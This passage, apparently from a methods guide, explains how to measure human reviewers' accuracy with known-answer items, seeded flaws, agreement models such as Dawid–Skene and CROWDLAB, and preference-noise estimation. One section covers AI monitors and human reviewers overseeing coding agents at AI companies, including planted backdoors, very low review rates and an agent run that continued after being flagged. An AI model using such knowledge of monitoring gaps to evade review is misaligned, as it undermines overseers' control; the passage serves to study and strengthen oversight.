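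The students all tended to guess too low, so asking more students would not have brought the average closer to the real prices, whereas a few known prices would have revealed the bias. The football forecasters had no common bias, but some were much noisier than others. An overseer can't tell in advance which group new reviewers will resemble, which is a reason to include some known-answer items even when the reviewers seem to agree.

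### Why verdicts need more items

All of this theory concerns numerical scores, so the square-root rule doesn't apply directly to reviewers who approve or reject outputs. A verdict contains less information than a score. If a reviewer gives 70 to an answer that deserves 60, the overseer learns the direction and size of the error, whereas a wrong verdict shows only that the reviewer was wrong.

The scarcity of flawed outputs adds to the problem. If 5% of outputs are flawed, a random sample of nine will contain no flawed outputs about 63% of the time, and a test without flawed outputs cannot measure the reviewer's hit rate.

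The square-root rule also has a different purpose. It minimises the error in the combined answers, where one person's misjudged bias is averaged with other people's. An overseer who sends each agent transcript to one person needs to know how good that person is, which takes a longer test. So for verdicts, √ℓ is better read as a rough minimum than as a target. The finding that the first few items are far more useful than the later ones probably still applies.

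### Choosing the items

A known-answer item is useful only if its answer is actually known. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give examples from a public set of paired responses whose answer isn't known. In one pair, both responses are competent short histories of the bed, and in another, both offer sensible tips for attending a seminar. If careful people would split evenly over such a pair, the overseer can't use it to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who chooses at random.

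Their second requirement is that the items have the same format as the real work and come from the same distribution, so that reviewers treat both alike. They advise using a few tens of items, or up to a hundred, partly because reviewers can more easily find ways to cheat when there are only a few.

To find suitable items cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences. It estimates the probability that people will prefer the first response in a pair, and the researchers pick the pairs for which this probability is furthest from one half. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs about which it was most certain. They suggest that experts make the final selection from the model's list of candidates, which would also catch some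 of the pairs where the model assigns a high probability to the wrong response.

The two requirements conflict, because the pairs with the most certain answers are usually the easiest. A reviewer who gets 98% of them right may do much worse on ordinary work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) recommends that known-answer items also cover edge cases and ambiguous tasks. It acknowledges that many tasks have no single correct answer, and leaves scoring reviewers against several acceptable answers to future work. For now, the best items are probably those whose flaw is hard to find but undeniable once someone points it out, such as a wrong citation in a long answer or a line of code that deletes the wrong file.

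The right share of flawed items depends on what the overseer wants to know. A 40-item test with the same 5% base rate as the real work contains two flawed items. For a reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the standard error of the estimated hit rate is then about 28 percentage points. An even split reduces that to 9 points and raises the standard error of the false-alarm rate only from 5 points to 7. The overseer can then calculate accuracy at the real base rate from the two rates. But a reviewer who notices that half the items are flawed may start to reject more readily, and the test would then measure a different criterion from the one the reviewer uses on real work.

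Some evidence comes from labelling tasks in which people were shown the correct answer after each known-answer item. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that an earlier study by Le and colleagues, in which people judged relevance, got the best results when these items were split equally among the labels. They also cite it for the warning that the choice of examples can bias the people who learn from them. Hidden items give no feedback, so the choice of items may affect reviewers less.

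Known-answer items also become less useful once reviewers can recognise them. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe how workers on online platforms spot and flag known-answer items that come from a small pool, and how browser add-ons can warn other workers about them. If one case in five is a known-answer item, a reviewer who handles 500 cases needs 100 different ones to avoid repeats, and reviewers who talk to each other need separate sets.

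### What happens when a bonus depends on the test

The statistics so far treat a reviewer's skill as fixed, but paid reviewers can also decide how hard to work. Liu, Cai and colleagues study an annotator who earns a bonus for passing a test and knows how the company will score it. If the annotator's effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the test grew longer. But a longer test also makes it safer to do work that is only just good enough, so the annotator reduces their effort to a level closer to the pass mark. The company has to adjust the pass mark and the pay to prevent this.

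The company still gains from a longer test, but slowly. Its loss from being unable to observe effort falls roughly as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of known-answer items, so going from 25 items to 100 reduces the loss by somewhat more than half. The result assumes that annotators weigh effort against pay quite precisely, which few people do. Still, the analysis is a good reason not to treat a pass as an estimate of skill, since passing may depend more on where the company set the pass mark.

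Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Each person looked at nine pairs of responses to dubious requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were known-answer items. For 45 people, these looked like all the others. For the other 45, each known-answer item had an added sentence that identified it as an attention check and gave the response to select. Everyone knew in advance that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on a check that looked similar to the other questions.

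Among people who saw the ordinary-looking items, those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who got at least one wrong were correct on 81.1%, a gap of 11 points. Among people who saw the labelled items, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking items are better at identifying good annotators.

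The result is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each half produced only 315 answers to the other seven pairs. Even if passes and fails were evenly split and every answer was independent, the four-point difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about five points. Those pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment can't show whether passing predicts accuracy on hard cases. And a two-item test is so short that someone who picks at random passes it a quarter of the time.

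### Telling reviewers the answer

Some overseers show reviewers the correct answer right after a known-answer item. Hettiachchi and colleagues call such items "visible gold" and tested them on a task where people drew boxes around faces in photographs. They used 140 images, ten for each number of faces from one to fourteen. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had already qualified for this type of task. The score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, with zero for a missed face.

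| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Feedback items only at the start | 75.5 |
| One feedback item in every five tasks | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then one in twenty | 75.7 |
| One in five, with a bonus for accuracy | 74.7 |
| Improved design | 79.3 |

The improved design showed feedback items often at first and then less often, gave another one to anyone who had just failed, and blocked people who failed three in a row and had a low average. A banner showed workers their current accuracy and whether it qualified them for a bonus. Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried paying by the number of faces, paying a bonus afterwards, dividing images into smaller tasks, and letting workers build on each other's boxes. None of these beat the version without feedback, and the last reduced the score to 55.6.

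The timing of the items had little effect on the average score, but quality declined as people completed more images if they had no feedback or had it only at the start. Quality stayed steady if feedback continued. Starting with many feedback items and then spacing them out kept quality steady with 11 items in the first 100 tasks instead of 20. This schedule also suits an overseer who only wants to measure skill, because the early items reduce uncertainty the most.

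How much of the improvement came from learning is less clear. Many workers in the feedback conditions left after a few tasks, and the improved design could block people, so part of the gain may come from losing weaker workers. The improved design also introduced several changes at once. The significance tests compared individual submissions, but submissions by the same person are not independent, and those without feedback came from only 24 people.

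Once feedback shows a reviewer the answer to an item, the overseer can't use that item to test them again, and their next score reflects what they just learned. An overseer who wants to both train reviewers and estimate their skill accurately should withhold the answers to some items.

### Seeded flaws in live work

Planting a flaw in real work avoids much of the conflict between being certain of the answer and making the item realistically difficult. The overseer knows that the flaw is there, however hard it is to find, and everything around it is ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes two similar and long-standing American practices. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray feeds of airport screeners and records how often they notice. Clinical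 laboratories have to process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside those of real patients, and face sanctions if they don't.

These precedents conceal different things. The airport test works only if the screener can't tell a projected weapon from a real one. The laboratory rule, as Pistillo and colleagues describe it, withholds the result, but staff could still know that a sample is a test and take more care with it than with a patient's.

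Pistillo and colleagues consider it plausible that seeded tests overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. For people, they cite a 2019 US Government Accountability Office report on covert tests in aviation security. They cite separate research for the same tendency in AI models, which matters when an AI system does the first round of review.

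Reviewers who know that any case might be a test may take more care over all of them. Their scores then still reflect their real work, at least while the testing continues. But if reviewers can recognise which cases are tests, they can save their effort for those, and their scores will be too high. Making seeded flaws look like real ones is therefore more important than keeping the testing secret.

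Another limit of seeded flaws is that they measure the hit rate only for the kinds of flaws the overseer thought to plant. They don't measure false alarms, so the overseer also needs some outputs known to be sound. The overseer has to track every planted flaw and remove any that reviewers miss, because a planted security hole can be exploited if it stays in live code.

### The people behind the AI monitors

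AI agents now do much of the research and programming at companies developing advanced AI. AI monitors check the agents' activity, and people review some of what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues want the companies to report how well this oversight works, measured by the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers in controlled tests. They propose a similar test for major decisions, in which agents make deliberately flawed proposals and the company counts how many its staff override.

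They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. For OpenAI, they infer from a March 2026 company post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of agents' internal coding sessions were escalated for review. For Anthropic, they combine several published figures. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. After AI systems filter and summarise the flags, people review about 50 a week, or one flag in 2,000 and at most 0.0001% of all transcripts.

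Both estimates depend on what the companies chose to disclose and on how Apollo interpreted it. Having people review only a tiny share of cases may be fine, because good monitors would send them the cases that matter. But the fewer cases people see, the more depends on how well they judge those cases and on whether the automated steps have already discarded the serious ones.

Nobody outside the companies knows how well the reviewers judge those cases. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers by planting failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts and measuring how many the reviewers missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review cases after the monitors, though a company may have run one without publishing it. They report that Anthropic acknowledges in its August 2026 Risk Report that it "did not run extensive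 evaluations" of the stages at which AI summarises the flags and people check them. They add that OpenAI has deferred setting standards for how reliable its reviewers must be.

The proposed measure would not fill this gap by itself, because it combines the performance of people and monitors. If a company plants 100 flaws, the monitors flag 90 of them, and the reviewers see all 90 but dismiss 30 as harmless, then 10 flaws go unnoticed and 40 lead to no action. The reviewers' own hit rate is 60 out of 90, which can't be worked out from either number alone. To calculate it, the company has to record the reviewers' verdict on every planted flaw they see.

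Speed also matters, because an agent can keep doing damage while its transcript awaits review. Pistillo and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week, according to the same August report. An incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week, although a company would presumably bring in more people. The company could learn little from a test under normal conditions about how accurately those people would judge cases in a hurry.

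If the company added five seeded flaws a week to its 50 reviews, it would need 12 weeks to reach the 60 catches in a row that put a miss rate below about 5%. That figure would describe the team as a whole. If six reviewers shared the work equally, each would have seen only ten seeded flaws, too few to reveal much about any one reviewer.

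## Scoring reviewers by their agreement with one another

Overseers often send the same output to several reviewers, so they have many outputs with two or three verdicts but no known answer. These verdicts are evidence of skill, because a reviewer who makes many mistakes will disagree with competent colleagues more often. The joint method of Liu, Steyvers and Ihler combined this evidence with a few known-answer items. Under stricter assumptions, an overseer can estimate accuracy from agreement alone.

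### Three reviewers and no answer key

Suppose that half the outputs are flawed, that each reviewer is as accurate on flawed outputs as on sound ones, and that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Two reviewers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

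The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. One pair of reviewers isn't enough to find it. An agreement rate of 74% could come from accuracies of 90% and 80%, or from two people who are both about 85% accurate. A third reviewer adds one unknown accuracy but two more agreement rates, and the three equations then have a solution:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

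Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so reviewer 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for reviewer 2 and 70% for reviewer 3.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%. Three people who are usually wrong agree exactly as often as three who are usually right, so the overseer has to assume the reviewers are better than chance. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) uses a more elaborate model with the same two solutions, and removes one by ruling out reviewers who are reliably wrong.

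### Noise in the agreement rates

In practice, agreement rates are estimated from a limited number of shared items. With 50 items, the rates above correspond to 37, 33 and 31 agreements. If reviewers 2 and 3 happen to agree on 28 items instead of 31, their rate is 56%. The formula then gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.12 = 1.28, and reviewer 1's estimated accuracy is 107%. When the true rate is 62%, reviewers 2 and 3 will agree on 28 or fewer items about 23% of the time.

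The estimate is unstable because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Reviewers 2 and 3 agree only 12 points more often than two people tossing coins would, and three more disagreements by chance would halve that margin. The overseer needs about 350 shared items to estimate reviewer 1's accuracy as precisely as 50 known-answer items would, with a standard error of about 4 points. Estimating reviewer 3's accuracy takes only about 1.6 times as many shared items as known-answer items for the same precision.

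*Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) adds confidence intervals to the three-reviewer calculation, so the overseer would at least see that an estimate near 100% could be much too high. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) gives an earlier method for such intervals and reports that they stay relatively accurate in some scenarios that break the method's assumptions.

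### Rare flaws

Raw agreement is also a poor measure of skill when flaws are rare. If 5% of outputs are flawed, and every reviewer in a pool has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, any two of them agree on about 81% of outputs. Someone who approves everything without reading it agrees with each of them on 86.5%, and would rank first by agreement.

The remedy is to use the covariance of the verdicts, which measures how far two reviewers' verdicts vary together beyond what their overall approval rates would produce. Someone who approves everything has a covariance of zero with everyone. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, derived the general relation for programs that sort items into two classes, and *Active Semi-supervised Transfer Learning (ASTL) for Offline BCI Calibration* (2018) restates it. If an approval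 counts as +1 and a rejection as −1, then

covariance = (1 − b²)(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)

Here b is the share of sound outputs minus the share of flawed ones. The balanced accuracy π is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound outputs that the reviewer approves, so 2π − 1 is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This difference is 0.7 for the reviewers who read the outputs and 0 for the one who doesn't.

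An overseer who doesn't know the base rate can still rank three reviewers correctly from their covariances, because the factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair. Calculating their accuracies requires the base rate. The factor is 1 when half the outputs are flawed but only 0.19 when 5% are, so the covariance between two reviewers falls from 0.49 to 0.09, and the overseer needs several times as many shared items to measure it equally well.

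### Mistakes that reviewers share

More data would solve the problems described so far, but not a failure of independence. Suppose that, of the three reviewers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, reviewers 2 and 3 learned the job from the same faulty guide. Each is as accurate as before, but they are now both wrong on 15% of outputs instead of 6%, and their agreement rate rises from 62% to 80%. The formula now gives reviewer 1 an accuracy of about 75%, reviewer 2 about 97% and reviewer 3 about 82%, which ranks the best reviewer last. All three estimates look plausible, and with thousands of shared items their confidence intervals would be narrow but centered on the wrong values.

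With a fourth reviewer, the overseer can detect this kind of error by applying the formula to every group of three and comparing the answers. If reviewer 4 is 80% accurate and makes independent mistakes, the formula estimates reviewer 1's accuracy at 90% in the two groups that contain only one of the faulty pair and 75% in the group that contains both. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tested this idea on groups of four classifiers (programs that sort items into classes). The correlations between the classifiers' errors were small whenever the groups of three gave consistent answers and large whenever the answers conflicted.

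The check can't detect a mistake that everyone makes, which is also why the joint method needs a few known-answer items. Suppose 10% of the outputs are well-written but wrong, and all four reviewers misjudge these 90% of the time but are 90% accurate on the rest. Every group of three then yields an estimate of 90%, while the true accuracy is 82%.

An irrational square root in the formula is another proposed warning sign, but a less useful one. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) points out that accuracy on a finite set of items is a ratio of whole numbers, so the formula should never produce an irrational root if errors on that set are exactly independent. The root of 0.64 in the first example is rational, and the root of the figure behind the faulty 75% is irrational. But the root of 1.28, which came from bad luck alone, is also irrational. Since some chance correlation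 is almost always present, an irrational root is weak evidence of a serious problem.

*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes experiments in which training classifiers on separate data and separate features kept their error correlations at around 0.01. On the same scale, two identical classifiers with 60% accuracy would score 0.24, and the two reviewers with the faulty guide score 0.09. If those two had scored 0.01, the estimates for the three reviewers would have been about 87%, 82% and 72%, which is close enough for most purposes. A developer can train classifiers on separate data, but human reviewers usually work from the same instructions, and the same difficult outputs tend to mislead them all.

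### The Dawid–Skene model

The formula for three reviewers works only if each reviewer is equally accurate on sound and flawed outputs, and it doesn't identify which outputs are flawed. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a more general method that is still a standard choice. It treats the true class of each output as unknown and gives each reviewer an error table, which lists the probability of each verdict for each true class. For verdicts of sound or flawed, the table contains a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and one minus each of these rates.

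The method has to find the error tables and the true classes together, although each would be easy to work out from the other. It does this with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between the two:

1. Start with a provisional class for each output, usually the majority verdict.
2. Calculate the base rate and every reviewer's error table as if the provisional classes were correct.
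3. Use the tables to calculate the probability that each output is flawed, and let these probabilities replace the provisional classes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

As Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) set out in *CROWDLAB*, step 3 multiplies the prior probability of each class by the probability of every verdict the output received. Suppose that after a few rounds the estimated base rate is 20% and three reviewers have these figures:

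| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | Rejects |
| B | 60% | 30% | Approves |
| C | 60% | 30% | Approves |

For a flawed output the product is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and for a sound one it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196. The probability that the output is flawed is therefore 0.0288 / 0.0484, or about 60%, even though two of the three reviewers approved it. In the next round the output counts as 0.6 of a flawed output and 0.4 of a sound one, so reviewer A's flag counts as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm.

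Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the true class. If C always copies B, C's approval adds no evidence, and the right probability is 72%. The method's error grows as more reviewers share a blind spot. If only one expert recognises a subtle backdoor in an agent's code, the method will count that expert's rejection as a false alarm and give less weight to their next one.

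### Full error tables or one score per person

Error tables grow quickly with the number of classes. A table for two classes has two free numbers, and a table for ten classes has 90. A reviewer who labels 200 items spread evenly over ten classes sees about 20 from each, which is very few for estimating that class's nine separate error rates. With two classes, the problem is that flawed outputs are scarce, and the method can only estimate which outputs are flawed.

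Goh and colleagues, who work at the data-quality company Cleanlab, argue for estimating much less. CROWDLAB, their method, uses one number for the accuracy of a typical reviewer and one weight for each individual:

weight = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − m)

Here s is the reviewer's rate of agreement with others who saw the same items, and m is how often the most common label overall matches the majority verdict. If a reviewer agrees with others 85% of the time, and always choosing the most common label would match the majority 70% of the time, the reviewer's weight is 0.5. CROWDLAB also includes a trained classifier with its own weight. The classifier helps on items that only one or two people have labelled.

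Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten classes. The photographs are easy and each has about 50 labels, so the researchers built a harder version. They started with the 25 least accurate people and added others, from worst to best, until every photograph had at least one label, which took 511 people. They compared each method's ranking of these people with their accuracy on the original labels. CROWDLAB did best overall, but it did worse when the researchers weighted everyone equally. With all the labels for each photograph, simple agreement with the majority was already highly accurate.

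This supports the argument that a simpler score can be better when there are few labels, but some of CROWDLAB's advantage may come from the classifier rather than from estimating fewer numbers. CROWDLAB makes fuller use of the classifier than the versions of Dawid–Skene in the test, even the one that counted the classifier as an extra reviewer.

The formula is also unsuited to rare flaws. Suppose 5% of outputs are flawed and each output gets three verdicts from the same pool of people as before, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The majority then approves about 93% of outputs, so m is 0.93, while s is 0.81. The formula gives each of these competent reviewers a weight of −1.6. Someone checking agent transcripts for rare misconduct would need a different baseline.

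Shrinkage is one way to keep the error tables. Carpenter (2011) placed shared prior distributions on all reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates, and included known-answer items where they were available. In *TrueLabel + Confusions*, Liu and Wang used a related model to diagnose the errors of trained in-house judges and reported that it consistently beat Dawid–Skene on real and simulated data. An overseer no longer has to program such models, because the free package rater, described in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fits Bayesian versions of Dawid–Skene and estimates each item's class and each person's accuracy.

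### CLARA at Facebook

In 2020, Facebook used a Bayesian model of this kind on a large scale, called *CLARA*, short for Confidence of Labels and Raters (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020). The company employed thousands of people to label content, some of whom decided whether posts broke its rules. CLARA estimated the overall rate of violations, an error table for each reviewer and the true label of each post. It could also use scores from machine-learning models. It drew many plausible sets of values for the quantities it estimated, which gave a measure of uncertainty for each one.

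Nguyen and colleagues explain in a company article that Facebook requested another review of a post only when that uncertainty about the decision was too high, which saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting. They also report that CLARA's estimates of violation rates remained unbiased when reviewer quality changed, and that its assessments of reviewers were accurate. But the published curve of accuracy against cost uses simulated true labels and simulated mistakes, so it doesn't show how CLARA handled mistakes that real reviewers shared.

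The developers acknowledged such mistakes in their article, noting that human errors often correlate with the difficulty of the task, and said they were working on an extension that would take difficulty into account. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022) presents a later system from the same company, in which a reviewer's accuracy can vary with a classifier's score for the item. A smaller organisation may struggle to copy either system, since half a dozen reviewers provide few overlapping verdicts and little information about how much reviewers differ.

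### When disagreement is not error

All these methods count disagreement as evidence that somebody is wrong, but reviewers can disagree about many AI outputs without either being wrong. Jin and colleagues use the term "partially subjective" for questions with several acceptable answers and at least one unacceptable one. Two careful people may prefer different answers to a request for travel advice, but neither should prefer one that recommends a nonexistent hotel. On such questions, scoring by agreement penalises reviewers with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

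*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita et al., 2025) instead scores each person by how consistent their own answers are. In the paper's example, people from two warring countries are asked who is winning. If most of them come from one country, a method based on agreement will discard the others as unreliable. To measure consistency, ARTICLE shows a language model ten comments that the person has labelled offensive or not offensive, and has the model predict that person's labels for the remaining comments. The score is the F1 of these predictions, and the method removes people who score below a chosen cut-off.

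The researchers tried this on 20,000 online comments from several sites and 2,338 comments from YouTube. A cut-off of 0.45 kept about 70% of the people in the larger set and 55% in the smaller. They then had the same language model, Mistral-7B-instruct, predict the combined judgments of Democrats, Republicans and independents. They compared the result with CrowdTruth, an established method that scores people by their agreement with others.

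| Group | Larger set: CrowdTruth | Larger set: ARTICLE | YouTube set: CrowdTruth | YouTube set: ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Republicans | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Independents | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Higher F1 scores mean better predictions, but the comparison favours ARTICLE. The method removes people whose labels the language model can't predict, and the test then measures how well the same model predicts the remaining labels. The scores could therefore rise even if the people removed were careful and their labels were just hard for that model to predict. A person who consistently applies a wrong rule is easy to predict, so the method keeps them.

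The scores are also noisy. In the larger set, Dutta and colleagues kept the original batches, in which the same five people label 20 comments, so anyone who labelled only one batch has a score based on ten predictions. When they repeated the process with other language models and flagged everyone below the median, the overlap between the groups flagged by any two models was 0.60 to 0.68, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. Two halves chosen at random would have an overlap of about 0.33. The overlap is therefore greater than chance would produce, but who gets flagged still depends a good deal on the model used. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from inconsistency and that it is less dependable for people with few labels.

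An overseer needs to know whether the task has one correct answer for everybody before choosing between agreement and consistency. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of whether a set of labels better fits a single shared truth or a separate one for each person.

### What changes when inconsistent people are removed

Filtering by consistency can change the verdicts that a developer trains on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT.) In PRISM, where people rated AI responses, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear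 reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

Such extreme cases are rare, but smaller inconsistencies are common. In 673 cases where one person rated two similar requests in PluriHarms, the ratings differed by at least 15 points 36% of the time. Some of those requests differed in substance, so some of the differences in ratings are legitimate. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. For PRISM, the paper reports that 20% of pairs were inconsistent in its main table and 55% in its appendix, based on very different numbers of pairs, so the PluriHarms figures are safer to use.

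To score individuals, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if that person's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the group rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. According to the paper, removing the inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

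A simulation in the appendix helps explain this figure. For each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and took the majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. A small panel can easily go either way on a borderline request, so a comparison with halves chosen at random would show how many of these changes are due to chance.

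It is also unclear whether the consistent half is right. Requests on the same theme can differ in severity, so a person who separates mild privacy harms from grave ones may get a higher ratio than someone who marks them all alike. The important finding for an overseer is that the filter both removes noise and makes the remaining verdicts stricter, and somebody has to decide whether that strictness is desirable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models trained on the data. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so an overseer can't avoid measuring it by recruiting particular kinds of people.

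A more direct measure is to show people some items twice. For verdicts of sound or flawed, the result sets a ceiling on accuracy. If a reviewer gives the same verdict on a share r of the repeated items, then

accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + √(2r − 1))

A reviewer who repeats 82% of their verdicts can be at most 90% accurate, and one who repeats 68% can be at most 80% accurate. Reviewers reach this ceiling only if their mistakes are random and independent each time. A reviewer with a firm misconception will repeat the same wrong verdict and may be far less accurate than the ceiling, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient.

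They recommend that each person repeat at least 15 to 20 items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. The cost is low because nobody has to establish the correct answers, but so few repeats give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who repeats 16 verdicts out of 20 has a true repeat rate between about 58% and 92%, so their maximum possible accuracy is between 70% and 96%.

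## Estimating how noisy a reviewer's preferences are

A reviewer who sees the same two outputs twice may pick a different winner the second time through carelessness or because the outputs are almost equally good. A careful reviewer might switch between two decent summaries, but should consistently prefer a working program to one that crashes. Developers who train on comparisons therefore use a model in which the chance of a mistake depends on both the reviewer and how much better one output is than the other.

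### The choice rule

In this kind of training, each output has a reward, a number for how good it is, which nobody observes directly. Reviewers only pick the better of two outputs. The developer then fits a reward model by adjusting its scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This requires a rule that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

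Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs, and β is the reviewer's choice consistency. A reviewer with a β of zero picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better output. In between, the reviewer picks the better output this often:

| | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 1 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 73% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
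| β = 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A reviewer makes more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality than when one is clearly better, so a raw score on comparisons depends on which pairs were in the test. Similarly, accuracy at telling sound outputs from flawed ones depends on the share of outputs that are flawed.

### What ten choices reveal about β

If the overseer knows the reward gap, β follows from the share p of correct choices:

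β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / gap

Eight correct choices out of ten at a gap of 1 give an estimated β of about 1.39. Nine correct would raise the estimate to 2.20, and seven would lower it to 0.85. Ten out of ten gives an infinite estimate, because a higher β always makes a perfect score more probable. A reviewer with a true β of 2 gets a perfect score at this gap 28% of the time.

The exact 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, which corresponds to a β between −0.2 and 3.7, so the overseer can't rule out that the reviewer is guessing or is nearly always right. Shrinkage at least keeps the estimates finite. With the Beta(8, 2) prior used earlier, ten out of ten gives an estimated accuracy of 90%, or a β of about 2.2.

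The precision of the estimate also depends on which pairs the reviewer compares. At a gap of 5, a reviewer with a β of 1 gets all ten pairs right 94% of the time, and one with a β of 2 almost always does, so ten such pairs can't distinguish the two reviewers. At a gap of 0.1, they are right 52% and 55% of the time, which is also too close to distinguish with ten pairs. Under the choice rule, a pair is most informative about β when the reviewer gets it right about 92% of the time. Even after 100 comparisons of such pairs, the standard error is about 15% of β.

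### Why comparisons can't separate β from the gap

In the table, a reviewer who picks the better output 88% of the time could have a β of 2 and face a reward gap of 1, or have a β of 1 and face a gap of 2. The probability of each choice depends only on the product of β and the gap. Doubling every reward and halving every β would leave all the probabilities the same, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help to separate β from the gap.

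The overseer needs other information, such as the true gap for a few pairs or one reviewer's true β. Alternatively, the overseer can fix the scale by convention, for example by defining the gap between two reference outputs as 1. Each β is then relative to that convention, which is enough for comparing reviewers. If two reviewers repeatedly judge pairs with the same gap, and one is right 88% of the time and the other 73%, the first has twice the β of the second, whatever the gap is.

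Many developers have simply set β to 1 for everyone, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*. Suppose a reviewer's true β is 2 and the true gap is 1. The reviewer picks the better output 88% of the time, and a developer who assumes a β of 1 will infer a gap of 2, twice the real one. In general,

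inferred gap = true gap × true β / assumed β

If all reviewers have the same β, this mistake multiplies every reward by the same number and doesn't change the ranking, but if their βs differ, the ranking can change. Suppose a reviewer with a β of 2 compares outputs A and B, and A is better by 1. Another reviewer, with a β of 0.5, compares C with B, and C is better by 2, so C is the best of the three. If the developer assumes a β of 1 for both reviewers, A will seem better than B by 2 and C better than B by only 1, and the reward model will rank A first.

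### Estimating β instead of assuming it

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether estimating β gives better results than a default of 1. In their experiments, a simulated robot learned to cross a grid of cells whose colours determined the reward. A teacher could compare two routes, demonstrate a route or stop the robot partway.

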